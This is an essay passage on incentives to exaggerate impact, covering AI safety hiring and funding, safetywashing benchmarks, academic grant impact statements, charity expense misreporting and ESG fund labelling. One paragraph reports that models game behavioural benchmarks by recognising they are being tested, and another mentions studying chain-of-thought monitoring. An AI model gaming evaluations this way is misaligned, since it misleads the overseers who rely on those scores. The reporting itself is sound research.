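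Some employers ask about indirect impact. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* requires a strong record of publications, open-source projects or internal work, but the duties include writing papers that "shift safety strategy or industry practice". In FAR.AI's *Research Lead* (2026), success depends on whether AI companies and governments change how they act, and publications "aren't the measure". The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* calls for scientists who can write research proposals that are "well-motivated, tractable, and coherent" and find holes in safety claims. Being able to find those holes is also useful for spotting inflated claims of impact, including the candidate's own.

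Job advertisements show only what employers say they want. An interviewer may still favor a candidate with a grand vision, and none of these employers has published a comparison of the people it hired with those it rejected. Observable skills are also not always useful, as MATS found with its coding test.

### Reasons for wanting the job

*We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertises jobs on Google DeepMind's main safety team, which Shah leads. The team wants people who believe that AI as capable as humans might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that they have a responsibility to act. Google DeepMind finds this hard to judge from a CV, so it encourages applicants to add a paragraph on why they would fit and another on why they want to join, and advises that "real reasons get much better results for this than corporate waffle".

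A reader who dislikes jargon will catch empty writing but may miss a false motive. Someone who mainly wants the salary can read the list of beliefs and write two plain, sincere-sounding paragraphs about them, inflating their conviction rather than their impact. Economists call this cheap talk, though interviewers can at least check whether the candidate understands the subject.

Hazell has described motives that such paragraphs usually leave out. Hazell wanted a job in AI safety, and the grantmaking post at Coefficient was the only one on offer. Hazell also admired people who worked there, and was running out of savings for rent and food. Part of Hazell would have liked to say that the choice came from reasoning from first principles about the most useful career, but Hazell says it did not.

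Although Hazell concluded that grantmaking has an unusually large effect only after starting the work, Hazell had by then seen it from inside and may have been right. Hazell could also speak frankly and safely, having left Coefficient and lined up another job. We can't tell from one account how many people in the field started the same way. Needing money for rent doesn't make anyone worse at the work, so an employer that penalizes candidates for admitting it will lose some honest ones and teach the others to leave it out.

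Employers also make indirect impact claims to candidates. The AI Security Institute promises "impact you couldn't have anywhere else". Google DeepMind tells recruits that Google's actions generally affect policy more than the same actions by other AI companies would, and that it seems plausible nobody else would have done much of its team's recent work. These claims may be true, but recruiters have as much reason to make them as applicants have to impress a fund. The institute especially needs such claims because it expects to pay most recruits to that job £85,000 to £95,000, well under half of the lowest salary in Anthropic's advertisement. Accepting the lower salary is better evidence of a candidate's conviction than a cover letter is.

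### Convincing the team leader

At Google DeepMind, a theory of change matters more after someone joins than when they apply. In a 2025 recruitment post, the company told applicants that they didn't need to arrive with a plan for solving alignment. Team members mostly choose their own projects, as long as they can find collaborators and convince Shah that the project "has a decent theory of change". Shah guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, though the post calls that number completely made up.

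The researcher therefore has to persuade one person, much as an applicant to the LTFF had to excite one manager. But Shah knows the subject, sees the work as it develops and will hear the next proposal, so exaggerating is riskier than it would be in a single grant application. Shared mistakes are more likely to survive, because if Shah and the team all overrate some line of work, nobody in the conversation has a reason to object.

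Shah also listed six things he hoped the team would accomplish by the end of 2025 and guessed that it would manage four or five. One was a close study of how far people can rely on a model's written reasoning to monitor it. Shah would count the study as a success if it produced the evidence, even if nobody could then use that evidence to make AI safer, unless the team should have predicted that. This is a fair way to judge risky research because it doesn't blame people for bad luck. But it also means that a project can count as a success when the last step of its theory of change fails, so a researcher who overstated that step might never be told.

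### The pressure against ambition

Employers who reward quick, visible results might discourage exaggeration but still steer people away from the most valuable work. In May 2026 Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, wrote that the typical safety researcher should tackle much more ambitious problems but that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". Braun thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious ideas that hadn't worked, or hadn't yet, and had received neither money nor acclaim.

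Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed about jobs, because many are at AI companies that push staff towards whatever problems are important at the moment. He didn't really agree about funding. He also doubted that the field needs more enthusiasm for ambitious ideas, because he finds LessWrong readers too credulous about them already. He gave the example of the attempt to completely reverse-engineer neural networks, which he thought had probably been bad for AI safety overall because of what those researchers could have done instead. He wished they had been much more careful in their claims about progress.

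Braun replied that ambitious proposals are very hard to evaluate because they typically lack good short-term milestones, though Coefficient seemed to be trying to overcome this. Braun gave the example of Steven Byrnes, a funded independent researcher who, Braun guessed, could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. Braun added that the original remark didn't mean grantmakers could easily fix the problem, which probably exists in every field.

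Neither of them offered data. Shlegeris's organisation has received a very large grant from Coefficient, so his experience with funders may be better than most. The pay gap also varies a lot. 80,000 Hours lists research jobs at Redwood, a non-profit, at $350,000 to $850,000, at least as much as the company salaries above. Researchers can also prefer modest projects on their merits. Shah prefers a series of achievable steps, which he calls "roofshots", and expects them to add up to more than a moonshot would, in less time.

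Short milestones can both discourage and encourage inflation. They expose researchers who promise a breakthrough but have no idea how to get there. They also penalise researchers who honestly say that a problem will take five years and may not be solved, and who could win support by inventing an early result to aim for.

### When capability work carries a safety label

*A rocket interpretability analogy* (2024) argued that many training programmes prepare people for well-paid, prestigious jobs as a flawed proxy for reducing AI risk, and that companies have commercial reasons to steer idealists towards safety work that also improves products. A commenter objected that interpretability is popular because it offers well-defined projects that people can make progress on, and that its lack of commercial use so far may, if anything, have made it less popular.

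Part of this problem is measurable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than how capable a model is. They use "safetywashing" to mean passing off general improvements in AI as progress on safety. Gabriel Mukobi, a coauthor, had received LTFF support for his master's degree.

The researchers first scored each of 26 chat models on capability, using its results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. The capability score was the weighted combination of results that differed most between models, and it captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to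 be less safe. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
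| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervision | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people equally by age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

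A company could raise its score on TruthfulQA by training a larger model and then announce that its model had become safer. That might be true, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods does less of some kinds of harm. But the score would have risen with the next model anyway, so the counterfactual impact of the "safety work" would be close to zero. A researcher who contributed to it would still have a paper, working code and a good reference, and would deserve a job on engineering ability alone. Everyone involved could have described the work accurately, apart from calling it safety work.

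The correlations don't show that any particular project was mislabelled, because they compare different models, and a technique might make one model more truthful without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score, which grades probability estimates, mostly tracks accuracy across models but may isolate honest uncertainty when methods are compared on a single model. The sample of 26 models is also small. The true correlation for Discrim-Eval could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to over 60%, so the paper is more convincing about the benchmarks at the top of the table than about those in the middle.

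Those models are now long out of date, and the problem has changed. AI companies came to report GPQA openly as a test of general reasoning, which removed the confusion in that case. Benchmarks of how a model tends to behave looked the most distinct from capability, but the AI Security Institute's team has identified models that game them. A good score may therefore mean only that the model recognised it was being tested.

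Labels on people can also become outdated. Anthropic's fellowship began as a safety programme, but Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that it now has five streams, including machine learning systems and reinforcement learning. Naming the streams separately is more honest than calling them all safety. But counting every former fellow as a safety researcher would overstate what the programme had done for the field.

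Critics have accused whole companies of safetywashing. Google DeepMind answered in 2025 that its founders were interested in AI safety in 2010, when being associated with it was clearly bad for one's prospects. That is good evidence about the founders' motives, but weaker evidence about why Google pays for the work now. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that OpenAI announced the programme hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation covering, among other things, the company's earlier dissolution of two safety teams. OpenAI presumably started planning the five-month fellowship before that day, so the investigation may explain the timing of the announcement but not the fellowship itself.

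### What promotion rewards is mostly unknown

AI companies publish very little about how they decide whom to promote. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) mentions performance-related bonuses for eligible employees but doesn't specify what counts as performance. More openness is possible, at least in hiring. Under civil service rules, the AI Security Institute has published all the selection criteria for its interviews.

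Promotion is easier to study where employers can count results. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) used records from sales workers at 131 firms. The Peter Principle is the half-joking idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. The data covered 38,843 workers, of whom 1,553 became managers (Fin24, *Why the wrong people often get promoted*, 2019). The best salespeople were more likely to be promoted, but the researchers report that high earlier sales predicted worse performance as a manager (summary quoted in Kling, *The Economics of the Peter Principle*).

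This was expensive, but Benson and colleagues point out that it may not have been a mistake, because the hope of promotion may have motivated sales staff enough to justify some poor managers. They also found that firms put less weight on sales in promotion decisions when the manager's job carried more responsibility and when sales staff already had strong performance pay, which suggests that firms were aware of the cost.

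Nobody in that study needed to inflate anything, because the sales were real. At AI companies too, an accurate measure of how well someone does one job can be a poor guide to how well they would do the next. A researcher with many good papers may be bad at choosing what a whole team should work on. The sales study doesn't show how often this happens in AI safety, where performance in both jobs is much harder to measure.

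Some useful work also produces nothing to count. Hazell found that a good grant earns little recognition because peers can't see who was behind it, whereas research gives them something to judge and credit. The same must be true of a safety researcher who spends a month talking a product team out of a risky feature. If managers count only papers and code, the researcher gets no credit and learns to write papers instead. If managers ask about influence, the researcher has to describe what would otherwise have happened, and claiming a larger effect may bring a larger raise.

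Without seeing the criteria, outsiders can't tell which of these is more common. Neither the practical tone of job advertisements nor the complaints of former staff is enough to show whether companies reward impact stories when they promote people. A senior title is no evidence that its holder made AI safer.

A company could check whether its promotions reward inflated claims of impact without publishing anything confidential. Suppose 50 employees seeking promotion each claimed to have changed a decision about releasing a model. Someone outside their teams could ask whoever made each decision how much the employee's work had mattered, without revealing the employee's claim. If employees who claimed more influence than the decision-maker recalled were promoted more often than colleagues with similar influence who didn't overclaim, the company would be rewarding inflation. Decision-makers forget,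 and some dislike admitting that anyone changed their mind, but the company can easily reach them. A fund seldom has access to anyone who knows as much about whether a grantee changed a law.

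## Impact statements in academic research grants: interview and policy evidence

Public funders of academic science asked applicants about wider benefits long before AI safety funds existed. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) added "broader impacts" to its review criteria in 1997, and Britain's research councils began requiring an impact plan in 2009. Researchers have since interviewed people who write impact statements and compared some promises with later reports. Nobody appears to have done either on a similar scale for AI safety grants.

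The British plan was called Pathways to Impact. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, it was a two-page description of how applicants would work with people outside academia and bring about change there. In a separate summary of up to 4,000 characters, applicants said who would benefit and how. The councils told them that scientific excellence mattered most and impact came second. The few who could see no route to impact were supposed to explain why in the plan, so in principle they could answer honestly.

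### What applicants admitted

Many academics didn't think it was safe to be honest in impact statements. For a doctoral thesis, *Instrumentalism and epistemic responsibility* (2017), Chubb interviewed 51 academics, 30 in Britain and 21 in Australia, where applicants for government grants had to describe the "national benefit" of their research. According to Chubb, Watermeyer and Wakeling's *Fear and loathing in the academy*, the interviews took place between 2011 and 2013 at two research-intensive universities, whose research offices helped find people experienced in writing grant applications. The interviewees ranged from philosophers to soil scientists, and Chubb sorted what they said by theme. The best-known paper from the project is Chubb and Watermeyer's *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (2017), which covers 50 academics and coined the term "impact sensationalism".

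A British chemistry professor said, "If I want to do basic science, I have to tell you lies." Asked about inflated statements, a chemistry professor answered, "Would I believe it? No, would it help me get the money – yes." An Australian philosopher thought it virtually impossible to write a government grant application without lying. Chubb reports that most interviewees seemed untroubled by the idea of having to exaggerate.

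Experienced applicants said anonymously that they or their colleagues wrote things they didn't believe. This is stronger evidence of lying than one blogger's account of being tempted, but many of the applicants were describing other people. An Australian law professor, for example, said that any academic who had never bluffed or embellished to get a grant would be in trouble with their head of department. This is evidence of what the professor thought was normal, but not of how many colleagues did it.

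Some interviewees justified exaggeration as necessary for survival, either their own or that of an underfunded field such as music or literature. Others said they were being imaginative rather than lying, or blamed the funders for asking an impossible question. Some saw the impact statement as separate from the research, so they didn't think stretching it compromised their integrity as scholars.

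Chubb compares this attitude with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which the speaker doesn't care whether a statement is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. An applicant who fills two pages with benefits may never have formed an opinion about how likely they are. The statement would still be inflated if it claimed more than the evidence supported, but the applicant would have no private estimate to compare it with.

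Many applicants had also partly misread the rules, assuming that the councils wanted proof of actual impact when the guidance asked only about potential benefits. But some interviewees said that asking who will benefit and how amounts to asking for a prediction. Interviewees also disagreed about whether the answers affected funding decisions. Some who had assessed grants said impact could decide the outcome, while others said it never did, in which case applicants gained nothing by exaggerating.

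Aidan Byrne, who had run the Australian Research Council, said in response to the findings that a small number of proposals went too far, but that most were accurate and experts examined them all. Chubb and Watermeyer (2016) quote this reply in *Impact sensationalism* and concede that headlines had sensationalised their research. Byrne had an interest in defending the council but also knew how it assessed applications. One British biologist received feedback calling an impact statement "a bit exaggerated", so reviewers sometimes notice exaggeration, though they are less likely to when it is plausible. A physicist who had read other people's statements admitted not knowing exactly whether the claims were true.

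Chubb accepts that 51 interviews can't represent all academics, and that having a role at the British university may have influenced the answers. Chubb also notes that interviewees may have exaggerated their accounts of embellishment because they were glad to vent to someone who listened. Interviews can't show whether this happened, how common inflation was, or whether it won grants.

### Why Britain dropped the plan

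UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which now oversees the research councils, stopped requiring Pathways to Impact on 1 March 2020. Research Professional News' *Memo reveals plans to scrap Pathways to Impact and Summary Impact statement* reports that UKRI's executive committee decided in December 2019 to drop the requirement in order to reduce bureaucracy. The government also said that applicants would no longer have to "precisely forecast" the long-term benefits of unpredictable research. A commentator in Research Professional News' *The Government wants to make applications easier* didn't recognise that description of the old rule, which had never asked for precision.

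Neither of these reasons for ending Pathways to Impact plans was that applicants had exaggerated, so the decision doesn't confirm what Chubb's interviewees said. Other critics thought the plans had achieved little. Fenby-Hulse, in *Ending Pathways to Impact statements should signal the start of wider changes*, called them a "blunt tool" and doubted that they had led to significant benefits that would not have happened anyway. The University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean* says that applicants often left the plan until last and believed it had little effect on funding decisions.

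The incentive to claim impact also remained after the reform. The University of Cambridge (2020) told its researchers that impact was still one of UKRI's assessment criteria and that they should now discuss it in the main case for their project. Applicants who used to exaggerate impact in a separate document could now do so in the main case. Two years later UKRI was consulting on what role impact should play in proposals. If an AI safety fund removed the impact question from its form but still chose projects by their expected impact, applicants would probably still have an incentive to exaggerate it.

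### Case studies written after the research

Britain also rewards impact that has already happened. The Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment held roughly every five years, helps determine how the government divides about £1.6 billion of research money among universities. Impact counted for 20% of the result in the first assessment, in 2014. Universities submitted case studies with evidence that their research had changed something outside academia, and expert panels judged the reach and significance of each change.

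It is easier to establish in hindsight that something happened, but it is still hard to prove that the research made a difference, even if a ministry cites the university's paper in a new rule. An economics professor told Chubb that demanding a tight causal story would favour narrow, immediate effects over big ones and force people to be dishonest.

Universities also choose which projects to describe, so one that submits its best ten stories out of 500 projects may get every fact right and still give a very flattering picture of what its research usually achieves. It will also tend to overrate the projects it picks, because those whose impact it overestimated are more likely to be picked (the optimizer's curse). A funder that paid for AI safety work after seeing its results would face both problems if projects nominated themselves.

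Watermeyer (2016), in *Towards a cartography of impact*, writes that academics prepared their case studies with only a speculative sense of what their impact was worth to the panels. Universities then edited the drafts. A soil scientist told Chubb about a similar trial in Australia, in which university staff "polished, worked and manipulated" her account. A coordinator had called it the clearest and most honest in the faculty, but the reviewers gave it a low mark. "It's not the cure for cancer," she said. The mark might mean that honesty counted against her, or only that her work had achieved less than her rivals' work.

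*Competitive accountability* draws on testimony from researchers whom British case studies credited with major impact. It describes a gap between how they had to present themselves and how they saw themselves. But in interviews reported by Wonkhe, a higher education website, most researchers said they had little help from their universities and did the work because they thought it was important. Some kept their outside contacts away from university managers, who told them they weren't "doing impact properly".

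The pressure can also change the research itself. An article from Fast Track Impact (2018) describes a British psychologist who admitted to doing bad research because they thought it was what was wanted. The article notes that the psychologist may have misunderstood, since quality has always counted for more than impact. But the psychologist had changed projects, and checking the accuracy of the impact claims would not have revealed the harm to the research.

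### Promises and reports at the National Science Foundation

Most research on the NSF's broader impacts criterion classifies what scientists promise. Kamenetzky's *Opportunities for impact* compared 360 abstracts of funded projects and found that biologists, engineers, and mathematical and physical scientists propose different kinds of benefits. *Evaluating the NSF broader impacts with the Inclusion-Immediacy Criterion* examined 300 nanotechnology grants, of which 109 included research or activities meant to benefit marginalised groups or reduce inequality. In June 2026, *A Framework to Characterize Broader Impact Activities* extended this approach to several funders, sorting activities by their audience and by how closely that audience would be involved. These studies show what applicants think a funder wants to read, but not whether they carried out the activities they promised.

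In *From intent to impact*, Woodson and Boutilier (2023) compared NSF project abstracts with the outcome reports that scientists filed at the end of their projects, using a representative sample from 2014 to 2017. Scientists proposed significantly more broader impacts in the abstracts than they recorded in the reports. This was true across the foundation's scientific divisions and for most types of impact, except those that served advantaged groups.

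Scientists inflating their proposals could explain this gap, but there are other explanations. A scientist who already has the money gains little from writing a thorough final report, so some benefits may have gone unrecorded. Other benefits may have come after the report, or the scientist may have honestly planned an activity and run out of time. All the projects had won funding, so a funder that favours optimists would produce the same gap. On the other hand, public abstracts often leave out activities described in the full proposal, so scientists may have promised more than the study counted.

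The foundation may not have given the criterion much weight. *Balancing Broader Impacts*, a dissertation based on surveys, interviews and the public discussions of a 2023–2024 task force, found that scientific merit still takes priority. Congress has ordered an evaluation of how the foundation applies the criterion and whether the criterion works. According to the American Economic Association, the plan includes interviews with staff and focus groups with scientists and reviewers.

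### When almost nothing depends on the statement

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every submitted paper to include a statement of the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. AI researchers were therefore answering a question much like the one funders ask, but with very little at stake.

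Researchers mostly wrote very little in their impact statements. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found an average length of 169 words. About 10% of all papers, and a quarter of theory papers, in effect opted out, for instance by writing "not applicable". The statements also leaned positive, with an average of 4.6 words meaning "positive" to 3.6 meaning "negative", and 1.3 meaning "strength" to 0.6 meaning "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a crude proxy, since an author can imply a benefit just by mentioning healthcare.

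Very few of the claims in these impact statements could later be proved wrong. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements. Nearly two-thirds mentioned who might be affected, but only 31 mentioned when effects might occur, and those rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from long-term ones. Some authors listed only benefits, and a few denied that their work could do any harm.

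Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers online, 37 of whom had submitted papers. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and more than three-quarters of those who submitted thought the reviewers ignored it. One said, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The sample was small and made up of volunteers, but their answers fit the short statements that Ashurst and colleagues found.

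Without a reward for their NeurIPS impact statements, researchers mostly put in little effort rather than exaggerating. This fits the economic models, in which people exaggerate because they are rewarded for it. It isn't a clean test, because NeurIPS also asked about harms and the research was already finished. The statements still leaned towards benefits, which suggests that some optimism remains even when no money depends on it. However, Ashurst and colleagues think some authors may have confused the requirement with funding applications, which usually ask about benefits.

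NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. The 2024 guidance, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), limits how far authors need to speculate. Authors who improve an image generator should mention deepfakes, but those who improve a general method for training neural networks need not. Elizabeth's proposed list of goals would similarly limit how far AI safety applicants need to speculate. The stakes for NeurIPS authors are still low. According to the version attached to *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), the organisers will reject papers without the checklist, but answering "no" is generally not a reason for rejection.

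### How closely AI safety funding resembles this

AI safety applicants also have to predict benefits before they get the money, and funders check even less afterwards. The NSF collects outcome reports that outsiders can compare with the abstracts, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund generally doesn't track what its grantees do. Applicants in both fields can also be confused about what funders want. British applicants thought the councils were asking a stricter question than they were, and Elizabeth may have thought the LTFF's managers were demanding grandeur when they didn't intend to.

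The biggest difference between academic and AI safety grants is how much impact counts. A chemist with a weak impact statement could still win a grant for the quality of the chemistry, but reducing risk is the whole purpose of an AI safety fund. Suppose reviewers mark proposals out of 10, and an applicant's exaggeration raises the mark for impact from 5 to 7. If impact makes up a fifth of the total, the exaggeration adds 0.4 points. If impact is all that matters, it adds 2. But a funder that cares mainly about impact also has more reason to examine the claim, while an academic panel may barely read it.

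Panels of specialists review academic grant applications. They can judge whether the science will work but may know little about who would use it. An AI safety grantmaker may have to judge both a technical method and its political effects, alone and in an afternoon. Academics can also apply to other funders, usually while drawing a university salary, whereas an independent AI safety researcher may have no salary and only a few possible funders, so a rejection hurts them more.

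Applicants in the two fields may also have different motives. The people who told Chubb about lying mostly did theoretical work and resented having to justify it by its usefulness. Those in applied fields felt much less conflict. One health scientist did everything in the hope of improving children's wellbeing, and several agricultural researchers worked for industries that expected practical results. Most AI safety applicants say they chose their work for its consequences, so they probably resemble the health scientist more than the chemist, and deliberate lying may be rarer among them. But an agricultural researcher soon finds out whether farmers use the results. Someone who hopes to influence a law on AI in ten years may care just as much about being useful, but has little more evidence of whether their work is useful than a pure mathematician has.

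## Impact washing by charities and investment funds: experiments and financial data

Charities and investment funds also raise money by promising benefits to other people. But many of them must publish accounts or lists of what they own, so researchers can check some of their claims against those records. Impact washing means presenting an organisation or investment as doing more social good than it does. People usually call it greenwashing when the supposed good is environmental.

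Someone who buys a leaky tent finds out when it rains and can demand a refund, but a donor who pays a charity to give tents to refugees may never hear about the leaks, because the refugees are the ones using the tents. The donor has to judge the charity by what they can see, such as its accounts, and an investor may go by a fund's name. This gives organisations a reason to improve those signs, whether or not their work improves.

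### Charities that report no fundraising costs

American charities must divide their spending among programmes, administration and fundraising on a public tax form. Many donors want a charity to spend little on administration and fundraising. In an interview with Poets&Quants (2024), the accounting professor Michelle Yetman recalled a report that half of non-profits claimed to have no fundraising expenses. According to The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising*, another project found that 37% of non-profits that had received at least $50,000 in private gifts in 2000 reported no fundraising or event costs, as did more than 18% of those that had raised $5 million or more.

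Some of these reports may be accurate, for instance if a related organisation raises the money. But *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006) concluded that the zeros were at least partly due to improper reporting. It also found that charities were more likely to report zero when their donations or their managers' pay depended more on how efficient their accounts looked. This pattern would appear if the reward caused the misreporting, but the two could also have a common cause.

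A charity can hide fundraising costs by reporting only the donations left after a fundraiser takes its fee. Suppose a telemarketing company raises $400,000 for a charity and keeps $300,000. The charity should report $400,000 in donations and $300,000 in fundraising expenses, but it could report only the $100,000 it received. If it also spends $700,000 on programmes and $100,000 on administration, this omission makes the share of its spending that goes to programmes appear to be 88% instead of 64%.

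*Misreporting Fundraising* looked for this practice by comparing charities' tax forms with the reports that states collect on telemarketing campaigns. Smaller charities and those with less accounting skill were more likely to leave out the fee, which suggests that many made honest mistakes. Charities that faced less monitoring were also more likely to leave it out, which could reflect either carelessness or opportunism. In either case, charities with accurate accounts are at a disadvantage when they compete for gifts, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out. They are in the same position as the honest applicant in the signal-jamming example.

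Even accurate accounts show only how a charity spent its money. A charity that spends 64% of its budget on an effective programme does more good than one that spends 88% on an ineffective one. Pressure to keep overheads low can also make it harder to tell which programmes work, because hiring someone to measure results may make a charity look less efficient.

A charity that measures its results can still choose which ones to publish. If it evaluates a useless programme at ten sites, and each evaluation has a one in twenty chance of showing a benefit by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a benefit. The charity can then truthfully quote that result in its next appeal and leave out the others. Donors could spot the omission only if the charity had announced all ten evaluations in advance. Universities can do much the same when they choose which research to present as impact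 case studies.

### Paying for some impact or for more

Impact washing would be less profitable if donors and investors cared how much good their money did. In *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (2022), Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues tested whether investors do, using an experiment with Dutch private investors in 2020. Each investor chose between two funds with the same past returns and risk, one of which also cut carbon dioxide emissions. For half of the investors, a €1,000 investment in that fund saved 0.5 tonnes, and for the other half it saved 5 tonnes. The researchers also expressed these amounts in terms of trees planted and kilometres flown.

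The researchers then varied the one-off fees over seven choices to find out how much extra each person would pay for the greener fund. To encourage truthful answers, they invested €1,000 of real money for ten randomly chosen participants, as those participants had chosen, and paid for matching cuts in emissions.

| Investors and what varied | Extra fee for the smaller benefit | Extra fee for the larger benefit |
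|---|---|---|
| Private investors, 0.5 or 5 tonnes | €42.49 | €48.78 |
| Wealthy impact investors, 0.5 or 5 tonnes | €48.38 | €49.64 |
| Private investors who saw both funds, 0.5 and 5 tonnes | €31.09 | €40.07 |
| Private investors who saw both funds, 0.05 and 0.5 tonnes | €28.01 | €36.89 |
| Private investors, 0.5 or 5 percentage points of extra past return | €12.82 | €121.22 |

The first two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. In the main experiment, 95% of investors could recall the exact saving afterwards, so they hadn't simply missed the numbers. The method could detect sensitivity to size, because people in the last row paid nearly ten times as much for ten times the extra return.

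The second row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on experienced funders. Those 118 people had taken courses in impact investing, joined networks devoted to it or asked their advisers for it, but they were no more sensitive to the size of the benefit than the others. Seeing both funds together made people slightly more sensitive, but they still paid less than a third more for ten times the impact. They also seemed to judge each fund against the one shown beside it. They offered about €37 for a saving of 0.5 tonnes when it was the better of the two green options and €31 when it was the worse.

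A fund that falsely raised its claim from 0.5 tonnes to 5 would therefore gain about €6 per investor at the midpoint of the estimates, and perhaps nothing. A fund that falsely raised it from zero to 0.5 would gain about €42. In such a market, the most profitable exaggeration is to claim some impact where there is none. Heeb and colleagues also warn that sellers gain by making a product with little impact stand out as the greenest on offer.

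Heeb and colleagues cite two other experiments in which people did pay more for a greater benefit, which in both cases was a donation stated in money. Investors may find the calculation easier when the benefit and the fee are in the same unit.

*Financing Climate Protection* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Eller and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 1,219 German investors and added labels. On average, investors would pay about 20% more for a fund with ten times the impact. A strict label gave the two green funds one and three leaves out of five, while a loose label gave the same funds three and five. Of the investors who saw the strict label, 21% would pay more than twice as much for the higher-impact fund, compared with 14% of those who saw only text and 9% of those who saw the loose label. But people tended to pay more for the same fund when it carried more leaves, so a seller who could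 choose the label would have a reason to pick the loose one.

### Pledges, holdings and what investors change

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) are a UN-backed set of commitments for large investors. Signatories promise to take account of environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they invest. By the end of 2021, nearly 4,000 institutions managing over $120 trillion had signed. *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) checked whether signatories kept this promise by combining investors' shareholding filings with ESG ratings of those companies from three providers.

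In the United States, the portfolios of investors who had signed the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) had no better ESG scores than those of investors who hadn't, and did not improve after signing. Signatories who reported taking no account of ESG scored 26% of a standard deviation worse than non-signatories. Yet American institutions attracted more money after signing, by 9% of a standard deviation, and were more likely to sign when they had recently performed badly. According to the researchers' summary for PRI, the extra money went into all their products, including those without an ESG label.

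Outside the United States, signatories scored 13% of a standard deviation better than non-signatories. If scores follow a bell curve, this small difference would move a typical investor from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The pledge was therefore a more accurate guide to scores outside the United States, where signing brought investors no similar inflow.

Legal uncertainty, as well as greed, might explain the American results. Investors there were less sure that the law let them consider ESG when managing other people's money. After a British legal body clarified in 2013 that UK law allowed this, British signatories' scores improved relative to those of other British investors. Gibson Brandon and colleagues found little sign of another possible explanation, that American signatories bought badly rated companies to reform them. The Americans reported less engagement with companies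 than signatories elsewhere did, and those who reported it had no better scores in later years.

Even a perfect score would show only that an investor owns good companies. Someone who buys shares in a wind-power firm on the stock market usually buys them from another investor, so the firm gets none of the money. The purchase may push the share price up slightly and make it cheaper for the firm to raise money later, but the firm might have built the same turbines anyway. Heeb and Kölbel (2021) describe how investors can make a difference by financing green companies that lack the money to grow, or by using votes and persuasion to improve companies that pollute.

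Many investors overlook this distinction. In *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025) asked 2,101 German retail investors and 182 academics who study green investing what would happen if someone invested €10,000 for ten years in a real climate fund instead of an ordinary European share fund. Among the retail investors, 76% agreed that this would make a relevant contribution to cutting emissions, while 62% of the academics disagreed. The median retail investor thought it would offset 10% of an average German's emissions over the decade, or about 8 tonnes. The academics' median was 2%, and their most common answer was zero.

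To explain their answers, the retail investors mostly described what the companies in the fund do, while the academics mostly discussed whether buying the fund would change what those companies do. The academics could be wrong, since they disagreed widely and only 26% of those invited completed the survey. Some published work also finds larger effects than most of them expected. Retail investors who learned of the academics' opinions lowered their own estimates, and the average annual fee they would pay for the green fund fell from 0.61% to 0.47%. Most still preferred the green fund to an ordinary one, so a belief in large impact was only part of its appeal.

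### Rules about fund names

ESMA (2026), the European Union's securities regulator, reports that funds which added environmental, social and governance (ESG) terms to their names received 9% more inflows, or 16% more if the terms were environmental. ESMA published guidelines on fund names in May 2024, and existing funds had until 21 May 2025 to follow them. A fund with an ESG term in its name should use at least 80% of its investments to pursue its environmental or social aims. If the name includes a word such as "environmental", "impact" or "sustainable", the fund should also exclude many fossil fuel companies. Funds with "impact" in their names must also show a positive, measurable effect.

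ESMA (2025) studied 924 funds whose managers had told shareholders about changes made because of the guidelines. Of these, 600 changed their names and 530 changed their investment policies, with some doing both. Most of the renamed funds dropped ESG terms altogether, and almost half of those adopted words such as "Screened", "Select" or "Committed", which sound responsible but aren't covered by the guidelines.

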